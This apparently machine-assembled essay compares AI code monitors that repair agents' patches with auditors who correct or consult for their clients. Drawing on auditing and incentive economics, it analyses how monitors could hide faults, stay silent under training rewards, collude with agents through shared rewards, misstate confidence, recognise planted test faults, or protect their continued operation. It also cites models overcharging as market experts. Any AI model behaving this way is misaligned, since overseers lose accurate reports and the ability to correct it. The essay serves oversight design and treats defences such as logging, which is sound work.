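# Should AI monitors also be allowed to repair what they monitor?

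## What it means for a monitor to repair, and why auditing is a useful comparison

An AI monitor is a model that checks the outputs or actions of another AI system, or its own. Developers use monitors because AI agents write more code and take more actions than people have time to review. Some monitors only report the faults they find, while others also correct them. Whether monitors should be allowed to make corrections is a fairly new question, but accountants have argued since at least the 1970s about a similar one, which is how much other work an auditor should be allowed to do for a company whose accounts it checks.

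Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to maintain its website, and an engineer asks the agent to speed up the search page. The agent's patch works, but it pastes whatever a customer types straight into a database command. An attacker could type a command instead of a product name and read other customers' records. The well-known fix is to pass the typed text to the database separately, as data. A monitor reads the patch before it goes live and spots the vulnerability. What the monitor can do next depends on the powers the shop has given it.

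If the monitor can block the patch, the patch never reaches the site, so the search page stays slow and the agent or the engineer has to try again. If it can only flag problems, it sends the engineer a note about the hole, and the customers' records are safe only if the engineer reads the note in time. If it can propose edits, it puts a safe version of the database command next to the original, and the engineer accepts or rejects it. If it can make the edit itself, it rewrites the command and sends the patch on. The engineer gets a fast, safe search page but has no way of knowing that the agent first wrote a dangerous command.

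A monitor reports a fault by recording it or flagging it to someone else, whether or not anyone fixes it. It repairs a fault by changing the output so that the user receives a corrected version. A silent repair leaves no record of the original output or the fault. But a monitor can both repair and report, by rewriting the database command and logging what it found. A log would answer objections to the silence, but not objections to the rewriting itself.

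### The case for repair and the worries about it

The case for letting a monitor repair is mostly that it saves time and money. If the monitor only flags the problem, an attacker can use the hole before anyone reads the flag. Blocking the command prevents the attack but also delays the faster search page, and somebody has to pay for a second attempt. A monitor that fixes the command stops the harm at once and delivers what the engineer asked for.

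Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, make a similar case about keeping AI systems within the law. They argue that these systems change so often that by the time people finish an inspection or repair, the system has probably changed again. They also cite an estimate that compliance with the EU's AI Act alone could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. They propose an "Inspector" program that diagnoses violations and a "Mechanic" program that edits the code, data, models or documents to fix them, then calls the Inspector back. The loop runs until the Inspector finds nothing wrong. Marino and Lane want the result to be ready for use without a person testing it, since waiting for a person would lose some of the speed. The paper sets out design goals and a proposed benchmark for automated repair, but leaves open how well it would work.

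Marino and Lane separate the Inspector, which finds problems, from the Mechanic, which fixes them. They mention in passing that an arm's-length auditor or a regulator could run the Inspector as an outside check, but add that an outsider might not see enough of the system to tell the Mechanic what to fix. Distance from the system makes a checker credible, but it can also make the diagnosis too vague to act on.

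People who would rather not let monitors repair have three worries. One is that a monitor would lose its independence, meaning its freedom from interests or commitments that would bias its judgment. A monitor that wrote part of the search page last week may be a poor judge of a patch that builds on it this week.

Repair also hides how often the agent fails. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 patches in a month, 50 of them unsafe, and the monitor silently repairs 40 and misses 10. The base failure rate, the share of outputs that are faulty before any monitor acts, is 5%. The residual failure rate, the share still faulty on delivery, is 1%. The next month, 100 of the agent's 1,000 patches are unsafe, but the monitor repairs 90, so the residual rate is still 1%. The shop sees no change, although its agent now fails twice as often, and if the monitor goes down for a day, one in ten patches delivered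 that day will be unsafe.

Finally, a monitor that can repair may have reasons not to report. If the organization judges the monitor by how rarely it interrupts the engineers, the monitor scores better by repairing a fault silently than by reporting it. A report may also expose the monitor's own earlier work if the new fault is in something it repaired before.

### What an auditor does

A company's managers draw up its accounts, and investors and lenders want someone else to check them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator, sets the auditing rules for companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1000* (2024) requires an auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and then to issue a report with an opinion on them. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. A misstatement is material, roughly, if a reasonable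 investor would care about it, and it can come from fraud or an honest mistake. The auditor is responsible only for the opinion, while management remains responsible for the accounts.

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the joint probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

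P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, link discovering problems to the auditor's competence and reporting them to the auditor's independence. Because this definition multiplies the two, audit quality is low if either is low, and a competent auditor who reports nothing is worth no more than an honest one who finds nothing.

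Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other, which DeFond and Zhang proposed in 2014, equates higher audit quality with "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". The two definitions probably agree most of the time for ordinary audits, but they can disagree about a monitor that repairs. One monitor might find 90 of every 100 unsafe patches, repair them all and report 45. Another might find 60, repair none and report all 60, which the engineers then fix. DeAngelo's measure gives the first monitor 0.45 and the second 0.60. By DeFond and Zhang's standard the first monitor is better, because it misses only 10 unsafe patches in 100, while the second misses 40. Much of the disagreement about repair depends on whether a person cares more about the state of the website or about knowing how good the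 agent is.

The *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), defines two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means that the auditor can reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or skepticism had been compromised. Auditors need both because investors cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, and an honest opinion is of little use to investors who don't believe it.

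It is not obvious what independence of mind would mean for a model, but part of it can be tested by checking whether a monitor's verdict on a piece of code changes when only its author differs. Independence in appearance carries over more easily from auditing, because it depends on what the engineer, the customer or a regulator can see of the arrangement.

IESBA lists five kinds of threat to independence: self-review, self-interest, familiarity, advocacy (promoting the client's position) and intimidation. The first three matter most for repair. A self-review threat is the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate earlier judgments or work that the present job relies on, whether the accountant or a colleague in the same firm produced them. A self-interest threat is the danger that money or some other interest will sway the accountant. A familiarity threat is the danger that a long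 or close relationship with the client will make the accountant too sympathetic to it or too ready to accept its work.

The test for self-review is whether the results of the work will end up in the accounts, or in the records and controls behind them, and whether the audit team will then evaluate that work or rely on it. The rewritten database command meets both conditions because it is part of the shop's code, and the monitor will have to judge later patches that depend on it.

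### Selling services and correcting accounts

An auditor can help a client in two quite different ways, and the comparison with AI depends on keeping them apart.

An audit firm can also sell its client tax advice, consulting and other work, which accountants call non-audit services. *How does joint provision of audit and non-audit services affect audit quality* (Gwilliam, Teng and Marnet, 2014) reports that audit's share of revenue at the largest American firms fell from 70% in 1977 to 30% by 2000. The argument for allowing these services is what researchers call knowledge spillover: a firm that has advised a company on its operations understands the company better and may find more errors in its accounts. The arguments against are that the firm earns extra fees from the client, becomes closer to its management, and might have to audit the results of its own advice. The paper concludes that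 regulators should ban or sharply restrict non-audit services wherever the benefits cannot be clearly demonstrated.

Quick and colleagues also raise the possibility, which matters for AI, that consulting work may solve a company's problems before the audit begins, so that a clean opinion is correct. An outsider who sees only the clean opinion cannot tell whether the problems were fixed or the auditor ignored them. The shop with its steady 1% is in much the same position.

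The other kind of help is part of the audit itself. Suppose a company counts a $2 million sale in December although the goods left the warehouse in January. The auditor notices and proposes an entry that moves the sale to the following year. The finance director agrees and changes the books, and the company publishes the right figure. This is an audit adjustment, a correction to the draft accounts that the auditor requires before publication. It isn't an extra service, because the company hired the auditor to find such errors.

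The PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010) sets out how an auditor handles errors. The auditor collects the misstatements it finds, apart from clearly trivial ones, and tells management about them in time for management to correct them. If management makes corrections, the auditor checks that they were recorded properly and that no misstatements remain. The auditor then evaluates any errors management left uncorrected. Management's choice of what to correct is also evidence, because a company that fixes the errors that understate its profits but leaves the ones that overstate them is showing bias. The auditor also can't assume that an error is a one-off, and has to consider what it implies about the rest of the accounts. If a monitor silently rewrote the error instead, nobody would be prompted to consider this.

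So the auditor proposes changes and management makes them. IESBA also treats changing journal entries as management's job, along with deciding which of the auditor's recommendations to carry out. It forbids auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers from providing those clients with any service that might create a self-review threat, but makes an exception for advice that arises from the audit, such as proposed adjusting entries.

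That exception is a compromise. If management accepts the auditor's suggested entry, the auditor's work becomes part of the accounts on which it gives an opinion, and IESBA acknowledges that such advice might create a self-review threat. It permits the advice anyway, presumably because an auditor who could identify a wrong figure but never suggest the right one would be of little use. The auditor is still not a neutral judge of its own suggestion, but management's signature ensures that somebody else has looked at it, had the chance to refuse it, and knows that the original was wrong.

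The four arrangements in the online shop line up with auditing roughly like this:

| What the monitor does | Nearest equivalent in auditing | Who changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the patch | The auditor withholds a clean opinion | The agent or the engineer, on a second attempt |
| Flags the hole | The auditor tells management about a misstatement | The engineer, if anyone |
| Proposes an edit | The auditor proposes an adjusting entry | The engineer, by accepting it |
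| Rewrites silently | The auditor alters the company's books and tells nobody | The monitor |

Blocking is only loosely comparable to what auditors do, since a monitor can stop a patch but an auditor can only decline to vouch for the accounts. Proposing an edit has a much closer equivalent in auditing. Silent rewriting has no acceptable equivalent. The closest permitted activity is bookkeeping, which is done with the client's knowledge. IESBA allows auditors to do it only for clients that are not public interest entities, and only when the work is routine or mechanical and takes little or no judgment, such as posting entries the client has already approved. By that standard, a monitor could fix a patch's indentation but could not redesign a database command.

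Investors ordinarily see only the corrected accounts and a clean opinion, so they may be unaware of an adjustment that management knows about. Whether a repair is silent therefore depends partly on who can find out about it. The shop would not learn of a repair from a log that only the monitor's developer can read.

The table omits non-audit services, such as consulting, because they resemble a different arrangement, in which the same model or vendor does two jobs. For example, the shop might ask the monitor to design the database as well as check the agent's patches, or it might buy the agent and the monitor from one vendor. Studies of consulting by auditors are relevant to those cases, but studies of audit adjustments are a better guide to a monitor that proposes edits.

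### Where the comparison fails

An auditor's client negotiates and pays the auditor's fee, and IESBA holds that this alone creates a self-interest threat. An AI monitor has no income to lose, although the company that sells it does. Training could still bias the monitor by rewarding it for delivering work smoothly rather than reporting awkward problems. But this bias would not come from a fee, so findings about how money affects auditors cannot establish that it exists.

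It is also unclear who would act as management. IESBA expects the client to name someone with suitable skill, knowledge and experience, who understands the aims and results of the auditor's work, oversees it and takes responsibility for what follows. This person need not be able to redo the work. The shop's engineer fits the description well enough, at least while there are few edits to read. The coding agent is a poor fit because it wrote the hole, cannot be held responsible and might accept any edit the monitor offered. Putting a competent person in the role takes up the time that Marino and Lane hope to save. With thousands of patches a month, that person's approval could easily become a formality.

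Models also differ from auditors in memory. A model's context is the text it works from when it produces an answer, including its instructions, the earlier messages, and its own work so far. A developer can start the same model in a fresh context, where nothing indicates that it wrote the repair it is now checking. An auditor can't choose to forget earlier advice. If self-review is harmful because the checker knows the work is its own, a fresh context should fix that, along with any familiarity built up over a long session with one agent. But it won't help much if the problem is that the model favors the kind of solution it would have written anyway.

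Developers can also have one copy of a model make repairs while another checks them. This costs far less than hiring a second audit firm, but the check is weaker. Both copies come from the same training and are likely to share blind spots, so the second may well miss a flaw that the first fails to recognize. IESBA similarly gives limited weight to separating staff within one firm. For smaller clients, having different staff do the extra work can count as a safeguard against self-review, but for listed companies, banks and insurers, IESBA holds that no safeguard is enough.

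Because an AI monitor can be copied, researchers can give the same thousand patches to two identical copies, allow only one to make repairs, and compare what they report. Researchers who study auditing can't run this experiment with a human auditor, who would already have seen the accounts the second time.

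## What theory predicts about incentives and hidden failures

Running two copies of a monitor on the same patches, and letting only one make repairs, would show whether the power to repair changes what a monitor reports. Economists can offer some guesses about the result, because they have studied for decades why an auditor who finds a problem might not report it. The payoff in their models is money, but much of the reasoning still applies if the payoff is whatever a developer rewards in training. Working out how far repairs hide a bad agent is easier, since it takes only arithmetic and no theory of motives.

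### Why an auditor might keep quiet

In 1981, Linda DeAngelo published a model of how an auditor comes to depend on a client. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarizes it. An auditor has to learn how a company works, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Audit firms competing for a new client bid less than the first audit will cost them, a practice called low-balling, because they expect to earn the money back in later years. If the client leaves, the auditor loses those later profits, which economists call quasi-rents.

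Suppose a company needs two audits. The first costs the auditor $130,000 and the second $100,000. A rival taking over in the second year would start from scratch at $130,000, so the existing auditor can charge that much and make $30,000. Competition for the job pushes the first fee down to $100,000, so the auditor loses $30,000 in the first year. If the client dismisses the auditor after that year, the auditor never recovers the loss, so a finance director who dislikes an auditor's objection can threaten dismissal.

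DeAngelo thought that an auditor's other clients would discourage it from covering up for any one of them. A firm with 200 such clients has about $6 million of quasi-rents at stake, and if covering up for one client would drive away the rest, even a 1% chance of discovery makes the cover-up not worth the risk. She called these quasi-rents a "collateral bond" and concluded that larger firms would be more independent. Simunic and Stein were not convinced, partly because nobody had shown that auditing has much of a learning curve. Arruñada (1999), in *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors*, accepts that the quasi-rents exist but denies that low-balling causes the problem. He compares low-balling to phone companies giving away handsets because they expect to keep the customer. He argues that banning the discount would make it harder for rivals to win the client, so the existing auditor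 would have even more to lose.

An auditor who also sells a client other services has more to lose if that client leaves. Quick and colleagues describe a 1988 model by Beck and others in which an auditor's consulting work makes the audit cheaper to perform. If consulting cuts the cost of the second audit to $90,000, the auditor stands to lose $40,000 instead of $30,000. The knowledge that makes the auditor more competent therefore also gives the auditor more reason to keep the client.

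An AI monitor may not have anything like a quasi-rent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for managing long-lived personal AI agents, warns that any scheme that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it something to lose from termination, and that a capable enough agent can learn to protect its position. That could apply to a monitor if its developer trained it over long periods of service and engineers switched off monitors that interrupted them too often. But a monitor rewarded separately for each patch has no future reward to protect. In that case, DeAngelo's model describes the vendor better than the monitor.

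The argument for combining monitoring and repair is knowledge spillover. Arruñada observes that the information needed to evaluate a company's control system is largely the same as the information needed to improve it, and he treats Simunic (1984), in *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence*, as the seminal study of the resulting savings. Similarly, to show that a database command is unsafe, a monitor must find an input that would break it, which gives the monitor much of what it needs to write a fix. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained an auditor model to write a test that it predicted another model's code would fail. They suggest that a developer could also give the failed test back to the coding model to help it repair the code.

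The spillover isn't automatic, though. Arruñada concedes that large firms use different teams for consulting and auditing, so less knowledge about any one client passes between them. Gwilliam and colleagues mention that a 1978 American commission wanted firms to set up procedures for passing such knowledge to the partner in charge of the audit. Two AI models that share no context would need a similar procedure.

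DeAngelo's formula gives a rough way to weigh the gain in knowledge against a loss of independence. Suppose a monitor that can only report finds 80% of faults and reports 95% of those, so it reports 76% of all faults. If practice at repairing raises its detection rate to 90%, the shop will learn of more faults than before only if the monitor reports more than about 84% of those it finds.

In another model, which Antle published in 1984, auditors may collude with management. As Quick and colleagues explain it, a company's owners can't fully observe how good an audit is, so management can pay the auditor to do less work or keep quiet. A consulting contract would make the side payment look legal. *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence* (Lee and Gu, 1998) models the same relationship between owner, manager and auditor, and finds that low-balling can be part of an efficient remedy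 if the auditor is also legally liable, presumably because an auditor that has yet to recover the losses from its low early fees has more to lose by colluding.

A reward shared between a coding agent and its monitor could have the same effect as a bribe. If a developer trains the two together and gives both a point whenever a patch ships, both get a point when the monitor lets a faulty patch through without reporting it. Training can then reinforce the monitor's failure to report faults, even if nobody intends it to.

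*How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services* objects that arguments about spillovers and impaired independence generally assume one auditor with one client, while real firms decide how much to invest in quality across all their clients. The objection applies at least as strongly to AI, because a vendor can train a monitor once and sell it to thousands of shops.

### When the same expert diagnoses and treats

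In other businesses besides auditing, the person who finds the problem may also sell the solution. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) studies what economists call credence goods, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A dishonest mechanic can undertreat a car by doing a cheap repair that doesn't solve the problem, overtreat it by replacing an engine that only needed adjusting, or overcharge by doing a cheap repair and billing for an expensive one.

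A monitor could make all these mistakes in some form. It might block one dangerous character in the customer's search text and leave others that are just as dangerous, or rewrite a database command that was already safe. It might also log a repair it never made. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the common advice to ask a mechanic for the replaced part. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something and may show whether it was broken. For a monitor's repair, the equivalent of the old part is the agent's original patch.

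A monitor that undertreats may be mistaken. *Doing Less for More* (2025) distinguishes undertreatment caused by a wrong diagnosis from intentional undertreatment. An engineer looking at an incomplete fix can't easily tell which it was, but the difference matters because a new reward scheme won't help much if the monitor didn't understand the code.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market keeps experts honest when three conditions hold. Customers must be similar, they must go ahead with treatment once diagnosed, and they must have either verifiability, meaning they can see which treatment they received, or liability, meaning the expert has to solve the problem. With verifiability, competition should lead experts to earn the same profit on every treatment. For example, if a cheap repair costs the expert 2 and an expensive one costs 6, prices of 3 and 7 give a profit of 1 either way, so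 the expert has no reason to lie.

Liability, by contrast, rules out undertreatment, but an expert can still solve a small problem and charge for a big one. A developer who rewards a monitor only for keeping the website secure is relying on something like liability. This gives the monitor a good reason to make proper repairs but no reason to report them.

An alternative is to have one expert diagnose and another treat. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) traces this idea back to 1973. It works well for prescription drugs, since a pharmacist can fill a prescription without repeating the diagnosis. It works less well for car repairs or surgery, where the second expert would have to repeat much of the diagnosis. *Credence goods, costly diagnosis, and subjective evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2017) proves that, in its model, separation always makes the best possible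 outcome achievable, even when nobody can see how hard the diagnosing expert tried. If a cheap treatment fails, the customer pays the diagnosing expert less and gives the difference to the expert who provides the treatment. The customer pays the same total either way, and so has no reason to lie about whether the treatment worked.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2017 laboratory study by Greiner and others in which people played doctors and patients. Separating diagnosis from treatment reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%. Overall, efficiency rose by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. The study is a reason not to expect too much from dividing the work between an Inspector and a Mechanic, as Marino and Lane propose, though Balafoutas and Kerschbamer don't suggest that separation is useless.

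*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets in which four copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, acted as experts of this kind and sold treatments to four other copies. When the experts were free to cheat and had no assigned objective, they always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Fraud almost disappeared when they were told to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff to both sides. Experts with no assigned objective were still dishonest when customers could verify the treatment. Liability ended undertreatment, but only because the rules forced experts to solve the customer's problem, and those with no assigned objective continued to overcharge.

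An earlier study, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), also found that liability improved these markets and verifiability did not. Markets became much more efficient when customers could see the objective that an expert had written into its model. This is weak evidence that a code monitor will cheat, because Erlei and Meub told the models to find a strategy for a game with players labeled A and B, where overcharging is a fairly obvious strategy. The models' behavior also depended heavily on one sentence about the objective, and that dependence seems more likely to carry over to code monitors.

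### Replacing fees with training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule assigns them rewards, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more common. Agarwal and colleagues say a model has an incentive to do something only in the sense that the training signal makes the model more likely to do it. The model doesn't have to want the reward or even know about it.

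Suppose the developer gives the shop's monitor 1 point whenever a sound patch reaches the website. The monitor has found a faulty one. If it repairs the patch silently, the repair works with probability r = 0.9, so silence pays 0.9 points on average. If it reports the fault instead, an engineer fixes it with probability h = 0.95. But the report interrupts the engineer, so the developer charges the monitor a cost of c = 0.2, and perhaps adds a reward of v for reporting. Reporting then pays:

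h + v − c = 0.95 + v − 0.2 = 0.75 + v

With no reward for reporting, the monitor does better by staying silent (0.9 against 0.75), even though the engineer is better at fixing the fault. Reporting becomes the better choice only when the reward, v, exceeds 0.15. At exactly 0.15 the monitor does equally well either way, like the mechanic who makes the same profit on either repair. The reward has to be larger when the monitor is better at repairing, so if r rises to 0.99, v has to exceed 0.24.

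The developer could also let the monitor repair the patch and log the fault. Logging interrupts nobody, so suppose it reduces the payoff by only 0.01.

| What the monitor does with the faulty patch | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Lets it through | 0 |
| Repairs it silently | 0.90 |
| Reports it and leaves it to the engineer | 0.75 + v |
| Repairs it and logs the fault | 0.89 + v |

Now any v above 0.01 makes logging better than silence. Most of the incentive to keep quiet in this example came from having to interrupt the engineer, which a log avoids.

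However, rewarding reports can encourage false ones. The monitor gets 1 point for letting a sound patch through, but 1 + v − 0.2 if it reports a nonexistent fault and the engineer leaves the patch alone. Once v exceeds 0.2, the monitor scores higher by reporting everything. So a flat reward works only between 0.15 and 0.2, and if the monitor becomes better than the engineer at fixing faults, no flat reward works. With r = 0.97, for instance, v would have to be above 0.22 and below 0.2. Rewarding logged repairs has the same weakness, since a monitor could collect v by "repairing" sound code. The developer can avoid this by giving v only for faults that a separate check confirms, but the check needs the original patch.

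The developer could also punish silence. If it inspects 5% of silent repairs and finds every unlogged fault among them, a penalty of more than 3 points makes silence worse than reporting, even with v = 0. Agarwal and colleagues borrow this deterrence logic from the economics of crime, where an offender weighs the gain against the chance of getting caught.

Agarwal and colleagues' main theoretical point is that deterrence can undermine itself. If catching a fault earns the monitor 1 point and each check deducts 0.02 points, checking is worthwhile when 5% of patches are faulty, because each check gains 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 points on average. If the agent improves until only 1% are faulty, each check loses 0.01 points on average, and training pushes the monitor to stop checking. The agent can then get worse without anyone noticing. They find that under ordinary conditions this game has no stable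 resting point, so they let the rewards change as the two models learn.

In a test on a small coding model, the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% with adaptive rewards but stayed around 60% with fixed rewards. The result comes from a single training run for each method. On a separate set of problems, the adaptive version declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems overall than one of the fixed versions. The test is therefore limited evidence that a fixed v might not stay right for long.

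They value a correct answer twice as highly as an error that the auditor catches. If the auditor could silently repair the code before anyone scored it, the caught error would look like a correct answer. The coding agent would then get full credit for the auditor's repair, and training would reinforce the habit that produced the unsafe command.

How the shop uses a monitor's reports can also affect their accuracy. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies models that report how confident they are. Rewarding a model for accuracy makes its reports informative, but if the same report also determines whether the model may act, the model can gain by distorting it. Suppose the shop lets the monitor repair a patch only when it reports being at least 90% sure of the fix. If the reward for repairing is large enough, a monitor that is 85% sure has a reason to report 90%. The paper finds that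 this distortion is predictable, so the shop could compensate by raising the threshold, at least if it knows the rewards well enough to work out by how much.

### How repair hides a worsening agent

Even a perfectly honest monitor can hide failures if it keeps no record. Let p be the base failure rate. The monitor detects a faulty patch with probability d and then repairs it successfully with probability r, so a faulty patch reaches the website with probability 1 − dr. The monitor also makes mistakes of its own, and spoils a share a of the patches that were sound to begin with. The residual failure rate is therefore:

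p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)a

Suppose first that the monitor never spoils a sound patch, so a = 0. In March the agent writes 10,000 patches, and 2% of them, or 200, are faulty. The monitor fixes 80% of these and leaves 40, a residual rate of 0.4%. By June the base rate has doubled to 4%, but the monitor now fixes 90% of the 400 faulty patches, which again leaves 40. A manager who looks only at what reaches the website sees a fault rate of 0.4% in both months.

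The monitor can improve by just enough to offset a decline in the agent without any unlikely coincidence. If the shop has a target of 0.4% and upgrades the monitor whenever the rate rises above it, the two changes will tend to cancel out. The steady rate is then evidence that the upgrades are working, but very little can be learned from it about the agent.

The second half of the formula matters more as agents get better. If the monitor spoils 0.5% of sound patches, the March residual rate rises from 0.4% to about 0.9%, and the monitor has caused more than half of the faults on the website. Repair reduces the number of faults only if p × dr is greater than (1 − p) × a. With the March figures, this means the monitor must spoil less than about 1.6% of sound patches. If the agent improved until only one patch in 1,000 was faulty, the limit would fall to about 0.08%, and a monitor that was useful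 in March could easily do more harm than good. A monitor that only reports doesn't spoil patches itself, although its false alarms might lead an engineer to break something.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

If the monitor logs its repairs, the shop has most of what it needs to work out the base rate. The log for June contains 360 genuine faults. The shop still needs the number the monitor missed, which it can estimate by planting faults. An engineer inserts known faults into some sound patches, mixes these patches with the real ones, and removes the planted faults before the patches reach the website.

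Suppose the monitor catches 180 of 200 planted faults. Its detection rate is about 90%, so if the log contains 360 faults, the agent probably produced about 360 ÷ 0.9 = 400, or 4% of its patches. With 200 planted faults, chance could put the estimate between about 380 and 420, which is precise enough to show that something has changed since March.

The bigger danger is that the planted faults aren't like the real ones. If the planted faults are easier to spot, and the monitor catches only 60% of the agent's own faults, then the agent produced 600 faults and the shop has underestimated that number by a third. A monitor that can recognize planted faults might also behave better during the test than at other times.

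Without a log, the shop could still estimate the base rate from the residual rate, but only roughly. If 0.4% of delivered patches are faulty and the monitor fixes 90% of faults, the base rate should be 0.4% ÷ 0.1 = 4%. Because the divisor, the share of faults the monitor misses, is small, a small error in it changes the result a lot. The same uncertainty about the 90% now gives a base rate anywhere from roughly 3% to 7%. The shop would also have to find the 40 faulty patches among 10,000 that had already passed a check.

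A second monitor offers another way to estimate the total. Suppose two monitors independently read the same batch of original patches. The first finds 60 faults, the second finds 50, and 40 faults appear on both lists. The second monitor found 40 of the first monitor's 60, so it seems to catch about two-thirds of faults. If its 50 are two-thirds of the total, the total is about 75:

60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

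Together the monitors found 70 different faults, so they probably both missed about five others. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they trap and counting how many of them turn up in a second round of trapping.

The method assumes that a fault the first monitor misses is no harder than average for the second. Two copies of one model are unlikely to meet this condition, and two different models may not either. Suppose there are 100 faults, half of them easy and half hard. Each monitor catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 50. They have about 41 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61, although there are 100. The overlap is large because the same faults are easy for both monitors, but the formula treats it as a sign that they have found most of the faults. Faults that neither monitor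 can detect don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

The monitors also have to work separately. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when several AI critics review the same answer, some may leave the work to others, and one critic's false alarm can set off more. If the second monitor can see the first one's list, the overlap between their lists no longer measures how good either is.

For the same reason, the second monitor has to see the patches as the agent wrote them. Suppose the first monitor repairs the 60 faults it found before the second one looks. That leaves 15 of the estimated 75, and the second monitor finds 10 of them. Nothing appears on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero. The shop learns that the first monitor missed at least 10 faults but can't estimate how many the agent produced. Worse, if six of the repairs failed and the second monitor finds four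 of those as well as the other 10, the formula gives 60 × 14 ÷ 4 = 210, nearly three times the right answer.

### Which problems a record would solve

The base rate of faults is hidden when the monitor repairs them without reporting them. If the shop keeps the original patches and a log of the faults, it can use either estimation method while the monitor goes on repairing, and it can score the agent on what the agent actually wrote. Keeping these records would also mostly fix the incentive to keep quiet, at least when logging takes as little effort as in the example. Saving both versions of every patch automatically would be safer still, because the record wouldn't depend on the monitor choosing to write one. However, there is some evidence from auditing that a duty to report corrections led to fewer corrections.

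A log doesn't solve other problems that come with repair itself. It can help an engineer find the sound patches that the monitor spoiled, but it doesn't stop the monitor from spoiling them or make it a good judge of its own repairs. It could even make the incentives worse, because it lets the developer trace faults to the monitor. Suppose the developer trains the monitor over a long series of patches and takes back the point for an earlier repair if that repair later turns out to be faulty. The monitor would then lose an extra point by reporting a fault in its own work, so v would have to exceed 1.15 instead of 0.15 for reporting to earn more than another silent repair. Giving the later check to a different monitor, with no stake in the earlier repair, would remove that particular incentive.

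Quasi-rents and side payments don't depend on a monitor's ability to repair. A monitor that could only report would still have a reason to withhold reports if its developer rewarded it for every patch that shipped, or if engineers replaced monitors that reported too many faults. Taking away a monitor's power to repair would leave that reason in place, and the faults it didn't report would reach the website unrepaired.

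## Studies of auditors who sell other services to the companies they audit

An auditor who also consults for a client knows the company better but has more to lose by upsetting it. Accounting researchers can't tell from theory which effect is larger, and they have been studying the question for more than twenty years. A few have run experiments, but nearly all the others look up in published data how much a company paid its auditor for the audit and how much for other work, then check whether companies that bought more of the other work had worse audits.

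### How researchers recognize a bad audit

These studies depend on companies publishing what they pay their auditors. Australia has required this disclosure since 1971 and Britain since 1991. Most studies, however, use American data, which became available in 2001 under a new rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. The usual measure is a fee ratio, the share of a company's payments to its auditor that is for services other than the audit. A company that pays $2 million for its audit and $1 million for tax advice has a ratio of one-third.

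Audit quality is much harder to measure. Outsiders see the published accounts but not what the auditor found, so researchers have to use indirect measures.

The most convincing measure of a poor audit is the restatement, a later correction of accounts that the auditor had already passed. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* (Habib, 2012) cites a US government count of 919 restatements between January 1997 and June 2002, and research showing that a company loses about 10% of its market value on the day it announces one. Quick and colleagues give several reasons to trust this measure: auditors and investors regard restatements as the best public sign of a poor audit, restatements tend to agree with the results of inspections, and Rajgopal and colleagues found that they matched formal allegations of bad auditing better than other measures did. However, if nobody finds the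 errors an auditor missed, this measure still counts the audit as good.

Other researchers look at going-concern warnings, in which the auditor tells investors that a company may not survive. Lenders may turn away a company with such a warning, so its managers have a strong reason to press the auditor to leave it out. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* (Geiger and Rama, 2003) describes the worry that lucrative consulting makes auditors "see things the client's way". This matters most in decisions that take a lot of judgment, such as whether to issue a going-concern warning. A common test checks whether the auditors of companies that went bankrupt had warned investors the year before. But an auditor who warned about every company would pass that test, and consulting might improve a company's prospects enough to make the warning unnecessary.

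The most popular measure is unusual accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it took in. If a company reports a profit of $10 million but took in $7 million, its accruals are $3 million. If a formula based on similar companies predicts accruals of $2 million, researchers call the remaining $1 million discretionary. Managers may have stretched the rules to inflate profit, or the company may just have had an unusual year. Researchers also check whether profits match analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by a cent a share. This measure has the same weakness, since some companies do so honestly.

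All these measures except the going-concern warning describe the accounts after the audit. Like the residual failure rate in the online shop, they therefore don't separate how well the company kept its books from how well the auditor checked them.

### The 2002 study and the replies to it

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first fees that companies disclosed under the SEC's rule. The sample was 3,074 nonfinancial companies that filed between February 5 and June 15, 2001, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. More than 95% of these companies bought other services from their auditors, though the SEC had believed that only a little over a quarter of audit clients did. The average company spent about half of its total bill on these services.

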